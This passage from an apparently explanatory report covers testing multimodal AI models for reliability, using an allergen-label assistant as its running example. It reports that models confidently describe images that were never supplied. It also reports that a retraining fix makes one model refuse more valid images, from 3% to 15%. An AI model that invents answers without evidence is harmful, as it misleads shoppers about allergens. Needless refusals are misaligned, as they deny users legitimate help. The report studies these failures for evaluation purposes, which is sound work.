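Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The researchers conclude that the models relied on learned associations between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it was using the image. The new images may also have been harder to interpret,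 as the researchers acknowledge. Swapping in different images that still supported the original answers would have been a useful control.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

By the time *Nature Medicine* published the study, the models it tested were generations old. Three months earlier, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) had reported image-removal tests on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The study's exact scores are therefore a poor guide to newer models, but its main finding about missing images held up in the *Mirage* tests.

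Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a mirage. For most models, adding instructions typical of benchmarks raised the rate to between 90% and 100%. If a shopper's photo of a label fails to upload, the assistant could therefore still give a confident answer about the label.

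Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images or video. This figure overstates how much the models depend on text, because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark had only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

Some of the problem lies in the questions themselves. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions without the images. On new questions from the same set, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording and structure of the questions.

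Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On three benchmarks, 23% to 26% of the questions remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Accuracy can fall below chance because the filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, and a model that repeats the same answer when it sees the image will be wrong again. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models included in the filtering.

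Newer questions reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from exams held in January 2026. The best configuration scored 94.8%. When the models received the images, their odds of answering an image question correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. Without the images, the odds were about a ninth. A model that answers 95% of the other questions correctly would therefore answer about 86% of the image questions correctly with the images and 68% without them. The models evidently used the images, but could still answer many of the questions without them.

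### Repairing and monitoring a named failure

Discovering that a model describes images that failed to upload is useful even if the tester does not know how often uploads fail. A developer can make the app check for a photograph before sending the question, without changing the model. The developer can also create more examples of the failure, train the model on them and test the fix on new ones.

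Ahmed and colleagues did this for ten open models. They suggest two reasons why models answer without visual evidence. One is that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image when the question gives away the answer. In their notation:

loss when ignoring the image − lowest possible loss = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is how much information the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the model knows the question *Q*, which is close to zero if the question makes the answer obvious. The other reason is that training data rarely include missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

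The experiments give more support to the explanation that the models lacked examples of declining to answer. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to match questions with the right images, without such examples, raised its rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 73%. The researchers then added questions with a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind, or a wrong image from another field, and trained the model to decline all three. This lowered the rate for every model they tried, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The true rates are probably lower, because GPT-5.5, which judged the answers, tended to overcount unsupported ones.

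To find out which examples mattered, the team retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations, this time without the matching step:

| Training examples | Unsupported answers, blank image | Unsupported answers, similar wrong image | Unsupported answers, unrelated image | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
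| Valid and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | Under 1% |

Training on valid images alone made the problem much worse. Adding blank images fixed only the blank-image failures, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images helped little when images were missing or wrong. A developer who knew only that the model "makes things up" might have chosen that general refusal training and left most of the problem unfixed.

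Once a failure has been named, the operator can also monitor it, for example by counting how many questions arrive without a usable photograph or how many photographs show jars. The operator can then begin to estimate how often these inputs occur in real use, which the sandbox could not show. A separate program can also check whether each image fits the question before the assistant's answer reaches the user. In one comparison, such a program let through about as many unsupported answers as the retrained model did, but resulted in fewer correct answers on valid images (38% against 45%) because it could only block answers, not improve them.

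*Mirage Probes* (2026) instead tries to detect the failure from the model's internal activity. For training data, it labels an answer as a likely mirage if the model gives the same answer without the image. This label can be wrong, because a model that examined the image carefully may still give the same answer without it.

How often the failure occurs matters more when the repair has side effects. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method of Ahmed and colleagues lowered unsupported answers from 45% to 9% on average, but raised the share of valid images that the model refused from 3% to 15%. If 1% of requests had a blank or wrong image, the repair would prevent about 36 unsupported answers per 10,000 requests and add about 1,200 needless refusals. At 20%, it would prevent about 700 unsupported answers and add just under 1,000 needless refusals. After a needless refusal,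 a shopper may only have to take another photograph, while an invented answer about a label could cause an allergic reaction, so the repair may be worthwhile even at 1%.

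## Measuring consistency across repeats and small changes

After confirming and naming a failure, a tester may still not know how often it recurs on the same input. An assistant that misses the sesame on a jar may find it if the shopper asks again. Testing each of 1,000 photographs once is enough to estimate the average share of wrong answers, but it can't show whether the same photographs fail every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

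Suppose two assistants each misread 10% of 1,000 labels. The first always misreads the same 100, and the second has a one-in-ten chance of misreading any label each time. Asking twice would often expose the second assistant's errors, because its two answers would disagree, but the first would repeat its mistake. However, the first assistant's developer may be able to work out what the 100 labels have in common and warn users about them.

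A model's answers can vary a lot even when the request stays the same. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% accuracy, with a seven-point difference between the best and worst. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the 43 video clips changed label across repeated runs, depending on the configuration. Accuracy can stay the same despite such changes, because a clip that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right.

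### Two scores for repeated tries

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times on the same input and *c* of the answers are right. Two scores describe what would happen in *k* of those tries, picked at random:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* tries is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them are. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. With *k* = 1, both equal accuracy, *c*/*n*.

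If five of six tries are right, pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. Any four tries must include a right answer, so pass@4 is 1. Of the 15 ways to choose four tries, five avoid the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. If the model does equally well on four variants of the question, the chance of getting all four tries right on all four variants is 0.33 to the fourth power, or about 0.01. The scores for six tries are:

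| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

Raising the observed accuracy to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average, so it makes models look more consistent than they are. In the example, this gives 0.83^4, or 0.48, instead of 0.33. The equivalent shortcut for pass@*k* consistently underestimates it, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains.

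Pass@*k* suits tasks such as programming, where software can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^*k* for tasks such as customer service, where an agent must handle the same request correctly every time. The allergen assistant is closer to customer service. A shopper who gets three different answers about sesame can't tell which is right, so a high pass@3 is of little use here. The two scores can differ widely on visual tasks. On the life-science images in *VIALS* (2026), the highest pass@3 of any model was around 40%, while every model's pass^3 was below 17%.

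A low pass^*k* doesn't show whether a model is inconsistent or consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately, as (2*p* − 1)² averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of tries that succeed on a task. A model that always fails or always succeeds on a task scores 1 on it, and a model that succeeds half the time scores 0.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November 2026, measures consistency across repeats and small changes. Its questions come in families of four, a seed and three variants, that test the same simple skill. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask for the colours of the third letters on a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonants on a whiteboard. Each question has its own picture and answer, so the variants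 differ more from the seed than a blurred copy differs from the original photograph.

The researchers wrote the seeds in May and June 2026. Each had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants per seed, each of which had to make at least one of seven models fail in the same way. This produced 315 families.

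Four people tried each seed, without calculators, web search or AI, and answered 80.3% correctly. The researchers kept the 251 families in which at least three of the four people had solved the seed. They then removed 115 families with problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task, and dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136. That left 544 questions, 316 of them with images. Human accuracy on the 136 remaining seeds was 90.8%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same answers to choose the seeds. Nobody measured human accuracy on the variants.

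Eighteen models then answered every question six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. The table shows the five models with the highest family pass^4 and four others:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
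| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
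| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. With only 136 families, each model's family score is uncertain by about four to eight percentage points, so neighbouring ranks may not reflect real differences. Refusals count as failures and affected only Anthropic's models. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 67%.

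### Steady and intermittent errors

The researchers' main measure is the family reliability gap, which is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. It ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Family pass@4 requires only one right answer in 16 tries at four different questions, and even GPT-6 Luna scored 98.5%, so the gap nearly equals 100% minus family pass^4. The near-perfect family pass@4 scores are also weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since a model that could answer only one question in each family would score 100%.

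The difference between pass@4 and pass^4 on single questions is more informative because it is the chance that four tries at a question include both right and wrong answers. It was about 25% for GPT-6 Luna but 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which got roughly 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Asking again would often help with GPT-6 Luna but would almost never correct a mistake by GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly over all questions and tries, its family pass^4 would have been about 70%, not 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

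Most failures also came from a single question in a family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had only one question the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Something about that variant's picture or wording probably made it harder. The researchers had checked it for ambiguity, but without human answers to the variants, it is hard to know whether people would find it harder too. Overall, though, the top models did about as well on variants as on seeds.

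For the allergen assistant, then, a correct answer on one jar is weak evidence about a similar jar. A tester with a budget of 600 runs could run 600 photographs once to cover more jars, or 100 photographs six times to see which errors are intermittent. A reasonable compromise is to run every photograph once and repeat a random sample. Repeating only the photographs that failed would miss intermittent errors on those the assistant happened to get right the first time.

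### Visual errors and extra reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one wrong answer for each combination of question and model. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and attributed 72% to perception. But the two weakest models produced a third of all the wrong answers, so the percentages reflect their errors more than those of the top five models.

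People and models also found different questions hard. On the original 315 seeds, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). On the final seeds, models scored 98% on mathematical tasks and 83% on visual ones. A tester therefore can't predict which labels a model will misread from which ones people find hard.

Many models can spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, raising the reasoning effort from low to very high increased pass^4 from 90.7% to 97.5% but left pass@4 at 97.9%. The extra reasoning made its answers more consistent on questions it could already solve some of the time, but did not help it solve new ones.

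Gains from more reasoning were much larger on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 5.7 points for reading text in images and 1.9 points for counting objects. Some models hardly benefited. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% overall at low effort and 85.8% at very high effort. Scores were much lower with reasoning turned off. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

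In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) also found uneven effects when they tested models on 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as why someone stopped running for a bus. More reasoning usually improved overall accuracy but reduced it on some kinds of question. A developer of the allergen assistant should therefore test whether extra reasoning helps with labels before paying for it.

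### Why these are not failure rates in use

GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate on single tries may differ from its error rate on simple everyday requests. The exam is probably harder than those requests because, as with *NaturalBench*, its questions were selected from ones that models had failed. But most of its images came from an image generator, and a shopper's blurred photograph of a jar could be harder than anything in the exam, so the exam's error rate is not a safe upper limit on errors in use.

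Family pass^4 is even further from a user's experience, because a shopper usually asks once. It is also hard for people to meet. Someone who made random mistakes at the rate people did on the final seeds, about 9%, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The top models' score of 85.8% therefore doesn't show that they are less reliable than people on these tasks.

The exam is better suited to comparing models. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after data collection had ended and the other two came out in its final week, so the exam largely avoids the bias against older models in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. However, newer models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, and the researchers used some of the tested models' answers to decide which questions to remove.

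### A harder perception test

The same model can score very differently on different sets of questions that people supposedly find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 image questions. Three people had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds, with zooming allowed, and the answer couldn't be inferable from the text alone. The researchers then removed questions that models answered too easily. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass@3, at 65.6%, although its pass@4 on *Humanity's First Exam* was 98.0%. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting.

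Much of the difference must come from the choice of questions. One published example asks how many rings in an image are exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, which seems a lot to count in a minute. The answer to the mug-counting example from *Humanity's First Exam* is only four. Neither score measures a model's general visual ability.

Su and colleagues report only pass@3, which they note is "not repeatable correctness". GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 is 65.6%, so its accuracy on a single try can't be higher than that and may be much lower. They also don't name the models they used to remove easy questions. If any of those models were among the eight they tested, the ranking may be biased against them.

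Repeated tries would not reveal the error in another of their examples. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. An assistant could just as consistently replace an unusual word on a label with a familiar one, so a tester needs to check repeated runs against a trusted answer.

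## Calculating a failure rate from test results

Repeated runs show how consistently the assistant fails on the test photographs. To estimate how often it will fail on shoppers' future photographs, the tester also has to account for how the test photographs were selected.

### A random sample

In the simplest case, the tester draws photographs at random from real use, so that each one has the same chance of selection. If the assistant fails on *k* of *n* photographs, the estimated failure rate *r* is *k*/*n*. Another random sample would give a slightly different rate. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for right-or-wrong answers as:

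standard error = √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *r* should contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. With 12 failures in 600 photographs, *r* is 2%, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.9% to 3.1%.

This interval is unreliable when tests or failures are few. With no failures, the standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and never has zero width. For 12 failures in 600, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 3.5%.

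If the assistant passes every test, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 1%. To support a claim of fewer than one missed allergen per 1,000 photographs, the tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

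*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the same rule to drug trials that record no harm, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For the allergen assistant, the rule assumes that the checker would have noticed every missed allergen and that the photographs were sampled independently from real use, so 300 photographs of one jar would not support a limit of 1%.

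Measuring a very low failure rate takes far more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million random tests.

### Reweighting the allergen-label results

A random sample contains few of the photographs that cause most trouble. If 2% of labels are torn, 600 random photographs will include about 12 torn ones. The tester may therefore test equal numbers from each group and correct for this afterwards, as in this invented example:

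| Photographs | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Glare | 8% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.40% |
| Torn label | 2% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.60% |
| Total | 100% | 600 | 71 | 11.8% (pooled) | 1.45% |

The pooled rate of 11.8% applies if a third of labels are torn. The reweighted rate of 1.45% is the estimate for real use, provided the shares used for reweighting are right.

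To find the standard error of the overall failure rate, the tester squares each group's share of real use, multiplies it by *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* for that group, adds up the results and takes the square root. This gives about 0.47 percentage points. Clear photographs account for 91% of the variance because they make up most of real use and their failure rate is based on a single failure. The overall rate would have been 1.0% with no failures on clear photographs and 1.9% with two.

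The upper limit of the usual interval, 1.45% plus or minus 0.92 percentage points, is also too low. The Wilson interval for the clear photographs alone runs from 0.1% to 2.8%. If their true failure rate were 2.8%, the overall rate would be about 3.5%, even with the other two rates unchanged.

Testing equal numbers from each group was inefficient if the tester wanted only the overall failure rate. A random sample of 600 photographs would have had almost the same standard error, 0.49 points. Testing about 420 clear photographs, 120 with glare and 60 with torn labels would have reduced it to 0.37 points. In the best split, the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's share multiplied by √(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the group's failure rate, so the tester needs a small pilot to estimate the rates. Equal groups make more sense for a developer who also wants to study torn labels.

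The standard error doesn't include uncertainty about the shares. If torn labels make up 6% of use and clear photographs 86%, the same test results give a rate of 2.6%. That change of 1.2 points is more than twice the standard error, and running more tests would not reveal it. Each percentage point of use that moves from clear photographs to torn labels adds about 0.3 points to the failure rate.

The tester should therefore publish the group rates along with the total, so that others can apply their own shares. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does something similar for text. It combines four question sets with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, describes the result as illustrative, and reports how that result changes under other weights.

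Some multimodal tests also mix random and deliberately chosen images. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can judge if a photograph properly documents physical work, such as fitting solar panels. It used 100 random rendered views from each of 11 simulated settings. Random views were rarely acceptable in seven of these settings, so 50 chosen views were added to each of the seven to get enough acceptable ones. The extra views help to measure how often models wrongly reject good photographs. But estimating how often a random view is acceptable would require using the random views alone or weighting the two sets differently.

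### Importance sampling

Reweighting groups is a simple form of importance sampling, in which the tester tries likely failures more often than they occur and then weights each result to compensate. Each weight is *p*(*x*)/*v*(*x*), the input's probability in real use divided by its probability of selection in the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *failure*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*v*(*x*)

*Failure*(*x*) is 1 if the model fails that test and 0 if it doesn't. In the allergen example, each group received a third of the tests, so a clear photograph has a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.333, or 2.7. The weights for glare and torn labels are 0.24 and 0.06. One failure on a clear photograph counts as much as 45 failures on torn labels. The weighted failures add up to 2.7 + 2.4 + 3.6 = 8.7, and dividing by 600 gives 1.45% again.

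The method underestimates the failure rate if the test never samples some of the inputs that cause failures. Suppose the tester skips clear photographs to save money and tests 300 photographs with glare and 300 with torn labels. With the same failure rates in those groups, the estimate is 1.0%, with a standard error of only 0.11 percentage points. The interval, from 0.8% to 1.2%, is narrow but leaves out every failure on clear photographs, and the tester could not detect the error from the results. Kim and colleagues state formally that every input that can occur and cause a failure must have some chance of being selected.

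A very small chance of selection satisfies the condition, but the estimate can still mislead. Suppose six of the 600 tests use clear photographs, each with a weight of 90. If the model truly fails on 0.5% of clear photographs, there is a 97% chance that all six pass, and the estimate will be near 1.0%. If one fails, the estimate rises by 15 percentage points. The average estimate over many repetitions of the 600 tests would be correct, but a tester usually runs them only once.

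Kim and colleagues take the common precaution of drawing a fixed share of the tests from real use. If that share is 10%, no test's weight can exceed 10, so a single surprising failure is less likely to dominate the result.

The method also fails if the tester doesn't know the weights, which is usual after an adaptive search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes similar problems with text. Importance sampling over inputs needs each input's exact probability, and it often finds no input that triggers the rarest behaviours, so the estimate is zero.

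Even with known probabilities, the tester has to decide which inputs to favour. In theory, the best choice is to sample only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Corso and colleagues show that this would remove chance variation from the estimate entirely. But it requires knowing the failure probability in advance, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Practical methods learn an approximation of this way of sampling during testing.

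Kim and colleagues did this with mathematical word problems. They wrote templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They made every version equally likely, so they knew *p*(*x*) exactly. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

The procedure first samples every value with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in problems the model got wrong, then samples again. After ten rounds, it uses the learned probabilities for importance sampling. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this took 156 times fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same precision.

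That figure is exceptional, since the next-best combination of model and template cut the number of tests by a factor of about 17, and some combinations showed no saving. It was also measured on a majority vote among 16 answers to each problem. With four answers, the saving for the same model and template was only 6%. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the ones that recur on particular inputs, which are easier to target. A shopper gets one answer, so the saving for the allergen assistant could be small.

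Still, the estimates could distinguish models that would look identical on an ordinary test. With majority voting on one template, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

A tester could apply the same procedure to photographs produced from settings such as camera angle, blur and label shape, if the operating distribution specifies how common each combination is. However, the procedure learns a separate probability for each setting, so if the assistant fails on jars with glare and on flat packets with small print, the procedure will also test flat packets with glare.

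The weights are easier to obtain when the tester samples a model's answers to a fixed prompt, because the model assigns a probability to each answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated how often models give harmful answers to particular prompts. For most prompts, importance sampling with 1,000 answers matched ordinary sampling with 10,000. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second sampling distribution. It generates answers from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. Both methods improve the estimate of *f*(*x*), the chance of failure on a given prompt, but a tester still needs *p*(*x*) to turn that into a failure rate for real use.

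### Correcting for grader errors

The calculations so far assume that every recorded failure is real and that the oracle missed none. When failures are rare, even an accurate automatic grader can distort the rate. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of photographs, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 2% of correct answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 100 real failures and 198 correct answers. The measured rate is about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms. The same grader would raise the reweighted rate in the allergen example from 1.45% to 3.4%.

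If the tester knows the grader's error rates, this bias is easy to correct. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *a* the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured rate = *s* × true rate + *a* × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (measured rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to adjust for imperfect medical tests. The tester estimates *s* and *a* from answers that people have also marked. In the example, the corrected rate is (2.98% − 2%) / (100% − 2%), or 1%.

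The corrected rate is very sensitive to *a*. For the same measured rate, the corrected failure rate would be 1.5% if the grader's true false-alarm rate were 1.5%, and 0.5% if it were 2.5%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty in *s* and *a* in the final interval. If people had checked only 200 correct answers to estimate *a*, the corrected rate of 1% would have a standard error of about one percentage point, and having the grader mark more photographs would hardly reduce it.

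Checking 3,000 answers would lower the standard error to about 0.3 points. But if those 3,000 were a random sample, the tester could ignore the grader and use the human marks directly, with a standard error of 0.18 points. When failures are rare, it can be more efficient to use the grader to select which answers people check. In the example, people could check all 298 flagged answers and confirm 100 failures, then check a random 1,000 of the answers that the grader passed. If they found no failures in that sample, the rule of three would put the failure rate among passed answers below about 0.3%. This takes about 1,300 human checks and removes the false alarms from the estimate.

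Checking some of the passes is essential, because a grader that misses most failures can make a system look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic grader for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one batch, the grader reported a failure rate of 0%. Without independent human marks, this result sets no upper limit on the true rate, because the grader may be unable to recognise the failures. If the tester knew that the grader caught 20% of individual failures, the upper limit after *n* answers without a flag would be about 15/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

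Hand-written scoring programs make mistakes too. Perrault and colleagues compared theirs with the majority opinion of human raters on 95 images. The program rejected 13 of the 33 images that the majority accepted, and accepted 4 of the 62 that the majority rejected. As a result, it accepted 25% of the images, compared with 35% for the raters. The researchers had deliberately left some ambiguous cases unscored, and individual raters also disagreed.

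A grader's error rates can change with the model it marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured *s* − *a* for a grader marking biology answers from two models and found 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by *s* − *a*, so a small value magnifies every other error. Using one set of error rates for both models on the biology questions produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A developer who updates the allergen assistant should therefore have people mark some of the new version's answers before reusing an old correction.

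The grader's error rates can also differ between groups of photographs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and limits the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human marks. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping answers by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human marks, as is usual for a tester on a small budget.

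### Related photographs and repeated runs

The standard-error formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which variants of the same seed usually aren't. Suppose the 200 photographs with glare show 20 jars, each photographed ten times, and all ten failures come from one jar. If the tester treats the photographs as independent, the Wilson interval for the 5% failure rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. But the test found only one difficult jar out of 20, and the interval for one failure in 20 runs from about 1% to 24%.

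Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which treats related questions as a group:

clustered standard error = √(*SE*² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *r*)(*y*ⱼ − *r*))

*SE* is the ordinary standard error, and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different tests *i* and *j* in the same cluster. If the tests in a cluster tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero, so the formula gives nearly the ordinary standard error.

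On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, Miller found that adjusting for clustering tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematical problems in ten languages, the adjustment raised the standard error by 88%, so its 2,500 questions provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. Failures from an automated search such as *VLTest* can be far more clustered, because many of them come from the same original.

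The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests its intervals still missed the true rate too often. They suggest a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. For the allergen assistant, the simplest remedy is to photograph more products and take fewer pictures of each.

Repeated runs on the same photograph are also related. Miller separates the variance into two parts:

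variance of the estimated rate = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of runs on each. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

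In that example, a tester with 600 runs gets a standard error of about 2.0 points by running 600 photographs once each, and 3.3 points by running 100 photographs six times each. New photographs therefore give a more precise estimate of the failure rate than repeated runs of the same ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs on one photograph in a million probably won't appear in a random test of 1,000. Importance sampling may find it, but only if the tester knows roughly where to look. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a forecast that works even when the test contains no failures. It uses the chance that the model would have failed on each input. The steps are:

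1. For each test query, measure its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is *f*(*x*) in the failure-rate formula. The tester can run the query many times or, for a specific answer, read the probability that the model assigns to it.
2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Higher probabilities have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest represents about one query in 1,000, and the tenth-highest represents one in 100. Plot the logarithms of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line.
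4. Extend the line to one query in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment. Convert the score at that point back to a probability.

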